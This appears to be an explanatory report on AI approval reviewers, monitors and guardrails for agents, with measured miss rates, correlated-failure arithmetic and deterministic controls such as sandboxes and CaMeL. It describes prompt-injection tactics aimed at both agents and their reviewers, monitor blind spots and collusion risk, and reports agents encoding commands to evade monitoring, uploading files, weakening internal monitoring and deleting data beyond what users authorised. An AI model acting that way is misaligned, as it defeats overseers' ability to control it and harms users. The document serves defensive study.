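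In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when the test also included those that delete or tamper with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee.

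OpenAI measured the reviewer's convenience by running it on requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This test assumes the staff's decisions were correct. If staff approved some requests without reading them, some of the reviewer's refusals may be right, and it may also have approved dangerous actions that the staff missed.

### How much a reviewer adds depends on the agent

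A reviewer can only stop an attack that the agent has already fallen for:

attacks prevented = attacks attempted × share the agent follows × share of those the reviewer stops

The Trajectory Labs test ran each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times, and its results show how much the middle term matters. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages, assuming the company's average for recent Claude models covers the three models in the test.

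| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) | 0 of 2,160 |

Turning on Auto-review prevented about 95 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, while turning on auto mode prevented about two on the Claude models. The sandbox may explain part of the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the comparison was with Codex's Full Access mode, which has neither a reviewer nor a sandbox. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

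For the Claude models, the test gives little evidence of whether auto mode helped. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, about two attacks would succeed on average, but there would still be about a 14% chance that none did.

The zero successes in 720 attempts are also weaker evidence of safety than they may appear, because the attempts cover only 72 scenarios and the ten attempts at each scenario are similar to one another. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false positives, zero successes in 72 independent scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3/72, or about 4%. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. When Anthropic first published the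 zero, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant human approval but asked for more independent confirmation that it stops injections.

### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the August study and commissioned the Trajectory Labs test. Researchers with no stake in the product have reported much less favorable results.

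For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine computing work, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code project). The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, a fixed rule defined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only that user's job for that ticket.

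Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the rule and labeled it. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

| Task | Dangerous actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 17 | 57 | 6 |
| Delete branches | 22 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
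| Restart services | 4 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 78 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones. Anthropic's March article had listed vague requests to clean up branches and cancel a job as examples of what auto mode would block. In this test, auto mode missed 17 of the 22 dangerous branch deletions and 17 of the 32 dangerous job cancellations.

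Some of the misses never reached the judge. The agent made 93 of the changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were dangerous. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list. This setup probably exaggerates the problem, because editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a real cloud store. Unreviewed edits can still do damage in practice, because some companies manage their servers through configuration files and apply changes automatically.

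However, unreviewed edits don't explain most of the failures. The judge let through 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it examined (70%) and blocked 32% of the safe ones. It caught broad deletions slightly more often than precise ones, though Ji and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. A command that deletes one colleague's branch looks routine without information about who owns the branch, which the judge can't look up.

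Auto mode also barely changed how often the agent finished the task without harm. The percentages that Ji and colleagues report work out to 38 of the 128 requests with approvals bypassed and 42 in auto mode. With only one run per request, a difference of four could easily be chance.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases close to the edge of what the user had authorised. Their test also used the April version of auto mode. Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to strengthen the judge, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic describes those attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the improvement may not apply to innocent misunderstandings about who owns a branch.

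Nobody gave the ambiguous requests to human reviewers. A person might do better because they know which job they meant, but the August study gives little reason to assume they would read the prompt closely enough to notice the wrong job number.

### Reviewing what a command does

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. Those instructions delete only the old build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

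Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace before a judge decides whether to allow it. Software records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and which network addresses it tried to reach. The judge receives a short report of these effects. If the judge approves, the changes stay, and if it refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

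Caper was compared with other reviewers on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious approach can cause harm, and on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that hides harmful behaviour. Each of the 102 tasks also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
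| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because both used the same agent inside Claude Code and the same judge model. The agent was Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and the judge was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Since neither is an Anthropic model, the results test auto mode's design and rules, and auto mode might do better with the models Anthropic normally uses.

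Making the judge stricter blocked many safe tasks without eliminating harm. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report of effects from Caper's judge, it blocked 61.8% of the safe versions and still allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. Having a model predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks.

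The study also adds evidence that the choice of agent can matter more than the choice of reviewer. With no reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the 682 tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. The five reviewers that judged only text, including auto mode, lowered the GLM rate by one to five percentage points.

Like Anthropic, Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, and they built the hidden-harm tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that does harm only after its first run. Caper also handles only shell commands and can't undo anything outside the isolated copy, so it has to block network access during the trial run. It would add little for the sales assistant, whose riskiest action is sending an email, because a judge can already read the email in the tool call.

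### How much more work could the agent do?

The gain from a lower miss rate shrinks as the agent does more work:

dangerous actions let through = dangerous actions proposed × share the reviewer misses

In the August study, human testers let through 910 dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 that auto mode let through. If those miss rates held in practice, the agent would have to propose about 7.8 times as many dangerous actions in auto mode for the same number to get through as under human review.

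Anthropic found that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, auto mode would let through 145, still 84% fewer than the testers did. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If dangerous actions rose ninefold too, auto mode would let through 1,044, or 15% more than the testers did. The data on code changes suggest much smaller growth, and removing the prompts lengthens the time between interruptions even if the agent does exactly the same work.

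Counting code changes probably understates the growth in activity. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, told Vorwerck that an agent he left running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. proposed three changes. The agent may have run hundreds of commands to produce them.

The result also depends heavily on both miss rates. The table shows the factor by which the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes could increase before auto mode lost its advantage. The 30% miss rate for a careful reviewer is invented because nobody has measured the real rate.

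| Auto mode's miss rate | Compared with the testers (86.4% missed) | Compared with a careful reviewer (30% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, planted commands | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 17%, real overeager actions | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 81%, ambiguous requests | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A figure below 1 means auto mode would let through more harm than the person even with no extra work. The bottom row is the least certain, because people might also miss far more of the ambiguous cases than of the planted commands.

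The calculation treats every missed action as equally harmful. An agent that deletes the wrong files overnight may keep building on its mistake until someone wakes up, whereas a person approving each step might notice after a minute. If the average miss did twice as much harm in auto mode, the 7.8 would fall to 3.9.

Companies can limit this by keeping people involved in decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can also block particular commands, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, these rules apply in every mode. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

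The sales company could use the same rule to require a person to approve the assistant's emails, including the one that mistakenly promised a refund. But if the assistant asked for approval of each of the 300 emails, that person would soon pass 50 prompts. After that many, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty.

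## Can one AI system be relied on to check another?

Auto mode and Auto-review both use one language model to check another. An AI checker can stop most of an agent's failures, even when both are the same model. But the checker can also be unreliable, and it adds nothing if it always fails on the same cases as the agent. In tests, models share far more of their mistakes than they would by chance.

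### The circularity argument

The argument against AI checkers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents sometimes do harm, through mistakes, planted instructions or aims of their own.
2. Detectors, judges and monitors are also AI models, and developers train them by similar methods on similar text.
3. They therefore have the same faults as the agents they check.
4. A system with a fault can't be relied on to find that fault in another system.
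5. So an AI check on an AI agent adds no protection.

Premise 1 is true, and premise 2 is mostly true. But "the same faults" in premise 3 can mean either that agents and checkers make the same kinds of mistakes or that they make mistakes on the same cases. Only the second meaning supports the conclusion. Writers and proofreaders both misspell words, but a proofreader still catches most of a writer's errors because the two rarely misspell the same word. The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, and finding out how often an agent and its checker fail together requires measurement.

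An AI system and the one checking it can fail together because they share mistakes. For example, a judge that learned from text similar to the sales assistant's may also treat one billing complaint as permission to promise 300 refunds. Ordinary tests can measure how much these mistakes overlap because no attacker is involved.

The two models can also fail together because the same hostile text reaches both. The attacker's email could include a second hidden line telling any reviewing software that the finance director has approved the export. If the judge reads the email, one message can mislead both models. How often the models make the same ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to this risk, since an attacker can keep rewriting the email until both fail.

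Finally, if training gave the agent a goal that its developer didn't intend, a checker built from the same model may have that goal too and let harmful actions through on purpose. Average miss rates are of little use here, because such a checker could do well on every test and fail only when it matters.

### Why a checker need not be perfect

An imperfect checker can reduce the remaining risk to a level a company can accept if it fails on different cases from the agent. This answers a related objection, that every checker needs another to check it, without end. That would be a serious problem if the last checker had to be perfect.

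If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases and the guard in a share *q*, the share in which both fail is

joint failure = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the two failures, where ρ is their correlation and the square root is the product of their standard deviations. If the correlation is 0, the guard is equally likely to fail whether or not the agent fails.

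Suppose the assistant receives messages that could lead it into a harmful action. It fails on 5% of them, and the guard would miss the harm in 17%.

| Correlation ρ | Both fail | Share of the agent's failures that the guard misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 58% |
| 0.391 | 4.1% | 81% |
| 0.51 | 5% | 100% |

With these rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.51, because the agent and the guard can't fail together more often than the agent fails. At that limit, the guard adds no protection. Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the joint failure rate. A guard that failed independently of the agent could miss 58% of cases and protect the company as well as the guard with a 0.25 correlation, so a weaker guard that makes different errors from the agent can be the better purchase.

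The correlation can also be slightly negative. If a company trained a guard on the assistant's past failures, the guard might work best on the inputs where the assistant is most likely to fail. In this example, the guard would catch all of the assistant's failures at a correlation of about −0.10.

Whether a published miss rate needs this correction depends on the cases used to measure it. The 17% here matches auto mode's miss rate in Anthropic's March test, which used overeager actions that agents had attempted. That rate already measures how often the guard misses an agent's failures, so multiplying it by the agent's failure rate is correct for similar actions. Most detector scores come from collections of attacks, many of which the agent would have ignored, so they can make a guard look much better than it will be on the attacks that succeed.

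### Do models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models err on the same questions. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two very accurate models agree often just by both being right. The researchers started from an older statistic called error consistency, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

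error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so their expected agreement would be 82%. If both are actually wrong on 60, both are right on 860, and their observed agreement is 92%. Their error consistency is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals ρ in the joint failure formula.

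Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), differs by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracies would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

The researchers first used CAPA to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers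 controlled for accuracy.

They then compared 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this, and the pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If this pattern continues, guards will become more accurate as models improve, but they will also miss more of the same cases as the agents they check.

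The study tested 130 models, all older than the current generation, on multiple-choice questions, so its results are indirect evidence about agents that send emails or delete files. Goel and colleagues also note that they found correlations and did not establish causation.

Later tests have measured how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is

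effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. If the guard in the earlier example were as strongly correlated with its agent as these judges were with each other, it would miss 81% of the agent's failures.

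*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.21. Copies of one model do much worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in such juries. At 0.95, a company that pays for five copies gets the equivalent of 1.04 independent judges.

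These tests show how much judges' errors overlap now, but not whether the overlap is still growing. Some of the measured overlap may come from items that humans labelled wrongly, because two judges that answer such an item correctly will appear to share a mistake. The tests also compare judges with one another, while a company needs to know how often its guard fails on the cases where its agent fails.

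### Checking with the same model

A model can still be a useful check on itself, because recognising an attack and resisting it are different tasks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on web pages containing prompt injections, most of which came from real websites. In one run, a model only had to decide whether a page contained an injection. In another, the same model carried out a user's task on the page, and a judge recorded whether it followed the injection.

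Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections a model followed were ones it also flagged in the detection run. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of the pages with valid results, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

These results suggest that the two kinds of failure, obeying an injection and not recognising it, overlap much less than the circularity argument assumes. The published accuracy figures imply that the fifteen models flagged an average of about 79% of all attacked pages in the same format, so they were nearly as good at recognising the injections they obeyed (74%) as injections in general. The comparison is rough because models that obeyed more often count for more in the 74% figure.

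A likely explanation is that the model has a different task in each run. As an agent, it has to use the page to help the user, and a planted instruction can look like part of the job. In the detection run, it only has to decide whether the page contains text meant to take control of it. A company that runs the same model once as a checker and once as an agent gives it two chances to avoid the same injection.

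The extra check also produces false alarms. Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer than 4% of them but caught only about 78% of the attacks. Some models are too weak to check themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, both missed the injection and followed it on 19% of pages.

For the check to work, it should take place in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and computer actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. The models were more lenient in the original conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection.

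In a test of code corrections, a model in a fresh conversation gave a working correction a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. When it rated its own correction in the same response, the figure fell to 89%. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had apparently sent them itself.

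Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference to its rating. The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and giving the model more time to reason did not consistently reduce it. The bias was usually strongest for actions the model had just produced, so developers can easily miss it if they test a checker on stored examples. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

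Neither study shows that self-checking would still work against an attacker who knows about it. BrowseSafe++'s detection test used fixed injections, and no attacker rewrote them to fool both the agent and the checker at once.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has used self-checking on a large scale. In March 2026 it announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. After an agent acted, the monitor reviewed the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

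According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. The monitor did catch agents encoding commands to get around monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet.

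The monitor read 99.9% of the traffic, but that figure doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour it caught. The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. At the scale OpenAI reports, 0.1% of runs would be at least 10,000 runs, around ten times the number of alerts. If staff are more likely to try risky things in custom setups, the uncovered runs could carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

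OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but it leaves the number of misses unknown. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = caught by the first method × caught by the second / caught by both

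Suppose the monitor finds 200 real problems and employees find 40. If 20 of the employees' 40 are among the monitor's 200, the estimated total is 400, so the monitor found half. If all 40 are among the 200, the estimated total is 200, and the monitor appears to have missed nothing.

The formula works only if the two methods find cases independently. Employees probably report conspicuous problems, such as deleted files, which are also the easiest for a monitor to find. Less conspicuous problems that both employees and the monitor missed don't appear in any of the three counts, so the formula would underestimate the total. Even for conspicuous problems, 40 out of 40 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%.

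One reader of the announcement objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to monitor itself, and asked why a scheming model would report its own schemes. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. He gave three reasons for using the strongest model anyway. First, OpenAI also checks each run with other monitors, including older models. Second, the strongest models are currently the best monitors on balance. Third, the misalignment OpenAI mainly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to, which gives a monitor no reason to cover for an agent.

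The reply is reasonable for the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI has found. An agent that uploads a file just to finish its task isn't scheming, and we can expect another copy assigned to find violations to flag it. But much of the evidence against scheming comes from the monitors, and if they shared a hidden aim with the agents, the record might look the same.

Using an older model as the monitor helps, but how much is uncertain, because older models are weaker and may share training data with newer models from the same company. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails in 5% of cases. A strong monitor that misses 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between its misses and the agent's failures, leaves undetected failures in 3.8% of all cases. A weaker monitor that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.2, leaves them in 3.5%. Neither is clearly better, which is an argument for using both, as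 OpenAI does.

The question of shared aims has become less hypothetical since March. In October, OpenAI was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The monitor also depends on agents' written reasoning, and in a statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

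On 29 October OpenAI described an expanded system with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that probes on a model's activations first select suspicious activity. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

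OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the reviewer finds four real problems in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 80 that the reviewer would recognise. Checking a random sample is better than comparing alerts with staff reports, because random selection doesn't favour conspicuous cases.

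But the sample measures only the probes' misses. A problem that both the agent and the reviewer consider harmless would not be counted. Internal coding traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, so the 5% sample does not apply to it. To estimate the reviewer's misses, OpenAI would need people or another independent check to examine the runs that the reviewer passes.

### Where independence can come from

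A company can make a checker differ from its agent in several ways, and each works better against some kinds of joint failure than others.

| Source of independence | Shared mistakes | Shared hostile text | Shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Helps if the checker has a fact the agent lacked | Helps most if the attacker can't alter the checker's input | Can expose a false account of events |
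| Different training | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | May help, but untested |
| Fixed rules | Catch only what their author foresaw | Can't be persuaded by text | Have no aims |
| Human sampling | Finds some, but people have blind spots too | Can find injections that fooled both models | Doesn't rely on a model to report honestly |

Giving the judges different inputs is probably the most useful approach for the sales assistant. As Zanolini (2026) argues in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, several judges that read the same document should count as one. The attacker's email can mislead a judge that reads it by claiming that the finance director approved the export, but that claim never reaches a judge that receives only the salesperson's request, the proposed recipient and the company's list of customer addresses.

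Separating the inputs this way can exclude facts that the checker needs. For example, auto mode's judge doesn't receive tool outputs, so it can't always determine who owns a file. OpenAI's monitor has the opposite problem because it receives the same context as the agent, including any hostile text. Network logs avoid part of this trade-off because they record the connections an agent made regardless of what the agent or an attacker wrote about them, provided that neither can alter the logs.

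Checking the same page in several formats can also catch more attacks. Chen and colleagues gave models each page as HTML code, as simplified text and as an accessibility tree, a structured description that screen readers also use. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of the attacks in its best format, and 88% when a flag in any of the three counted. But false alarms accumulate across formats. The model flagged 35% of harmless pages in one format alone, so counting any flag would block at least that share.

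Separately trained models are less independent than the variety of brand names suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. In the earlier example, switching to a different model would therefore reduce joint failures from about 3.9% to 2.8%, which is useful but still far from the 0.85% that independence would give. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of judge sold by other vendors. The two kinds still made many of the same mistakes, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

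Attacks also tend to succeed against different models on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked seven models from several developers on 1,024 tasks, rewriting the injections separately for each model. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted best, but the attacks still succeeded against it on 314 tasks. On 284 of those, they also succeeded against all six other models. If the models had failed independently at their own rates, the attacks would have beaten all seven on only about 127 tasks. A second model from another company is therefore least likely to resist where the first has already failed. Because the wording could differ from model to model, the results don't show that one email would fool them all.

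A fixed rule differs from an agent far more than a second model does. A rule that allows email only to addresses already on file doesn't interpret language, so an attacker can't manipulate it through wording. But it would let the refund promise through, because all 300 customers' addresses are on file. A rule fails in cases its author overlooked, and those cases may have little to do with what confuses a language model.

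People miss some of the same things AI misses, so they are not a fully independent check. In Anthropic's August study, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch. However, a reviewer with a morning to examine 50 completed runs might notice much more.

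People can review a random sample of runs to get an unbiased estimate of what the AI checks miss, but this is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no problems, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 problems in 10 million runs. Reviewers can use their time better by concentrating on runs where a miss would do serious harm, such as those with access to customer data, as long as they also review a small random sample. They can also plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, though this measures only the kinds of violation they thought to plant.

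On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

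## What do AI guardrails add to access limits and sandboxes?

Deterministic controls, such as permissions and sandboxes, limit the damage even when an agent and its AI guardrails fail on the same message. AI guardrails mainly add a check on whether an action within those limits is the one the user wanted, which deterministic controls can't provide.

### Limits on data, code, connections and tools

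Least privilege means giving an agent only the data and tools its task needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend running each database query with the permissions of the person the agent is working for, and filtering the results before the model receives them. If a salesperson can't open a record in the normal application, the assistant can't open it for them either. Telling the model to keep the record private is much weaker, because someone may get the model to ignore the instruction.

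A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where an agent can run commands without changing anything outside. Sandboxes matter most for coding agents. They help less with the sales assistant, because it does its riskiest work through the mail tool, which has to reach outside the sandbox.

Outbound network limits block every connection except those on a list, so even a hijacked agent can't send data straight to an attacker's server. Under a default-deny tool policy, software likewise refuses any tool call that no rule allows. The rules can also check the details of a call, for example by allowing a reply only to the person who wrote in. The SANS and AWS guidance calls this the most critical design pattern for securing agents.

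### Planning before reading

These limits still allow a hostile email to influence which permitted actions the assistant takes. Separation designs prevent much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. The best-known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
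2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan requires reading untrusted text, a second, "quarantined" model extracts the needed information. This model has no tools.
4. The software stores the result with labels recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a policy.

For the sales assistant, the plan might be to fetch the morning's messages, extract each order number, look up the order and reply to the sender. Only the quarantined model reads the hidden line about the ten largest customers. That line could make the model return the wrong order number, but it couldn't add a query or an email to the plan. A policy on the labels could stop the software from sending an order's details to anyone except the customer who placed it.

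CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). However, *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original results, task success fell by several points and CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. It found that protecting each agent separately does not guarantee that the whole system is secure. The paper therefore introduces a successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, which keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels whenever one agent calls another. The table gives the attack success rate over 949 attacks on each model.

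| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents also became less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

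GPT-5.5 therefore lost usefulness without any measured gain in security. The protection could still help against other attacks, because the tests used a fixed set and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might succeed. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. But the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on the labels, so the results don't show how well it stops an attacker from changing the data in a planned step.

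Much of the lost usefulness comes from having to plan before reading untrusted data. For example, the assistant has to read a customer's email to learn that they want to move a delivery. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents need to revise their plans as they work, but acknowledges that untrusted data can then influence the new plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise: one agent explores the untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent, which acts. Longer hints make the system more useful but less secure. In tests, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness, but it offers no formal security guarantee.

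Even a formal guarantee may cover only prompt injections. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. If the assistant misreads the salesperson's request and plans to promise 300 refunds, it could still pass this test, because the reference agent would make the same promises.

### The controls applied to the sales assistant

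Each control in the table would stop some harm to the sales company, but also some ordinary work.

| Control | Makes impossible | Leaves possible | Legitimate work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: a database view with order details only | Leaking payment details | Leaking order details | Answering questions about a payment |
| Sandbox for any scripts the assistant writes | Scripts changing files on company systems | Harm through the mail tool | Saving a report directly to a shared drive |
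| Outbound limit: email only to addresses on file | Emailing data to an unknown address | Emailing one customer's details to another, or 300 refund promises | Replying to new customers |
| Default-deny tools: look up only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender | Querying the ten largest customers, or emailing 300 people who didn't write in | A false promise in a single reply | Warning other customers about the same billing error |
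| Separation: plan before reading any email | Planted text adding a step to the plan | Planted text changing a reply, or a bad plan | Requests that need a new plan after reading |

These limits hold only if the rules are correct and the agent can't change them. The outbound limit is a problem for a sales team, because new enquiries come from people who aren't on file. The default-deny rule would let the assistant answer these people and still prevent a bulk leak, but someone has to write the rule, and the mail system has to verify who sent each message.

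### What security teams and agencies advise

In September 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported four recurring failures from six months of testing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists them as

- no restriction on who could use the agent,
- tools that allowed the agent to run arbitrary code,
- no limits on outbound connections, and
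- passwords and access keys stored where the agent could read them.

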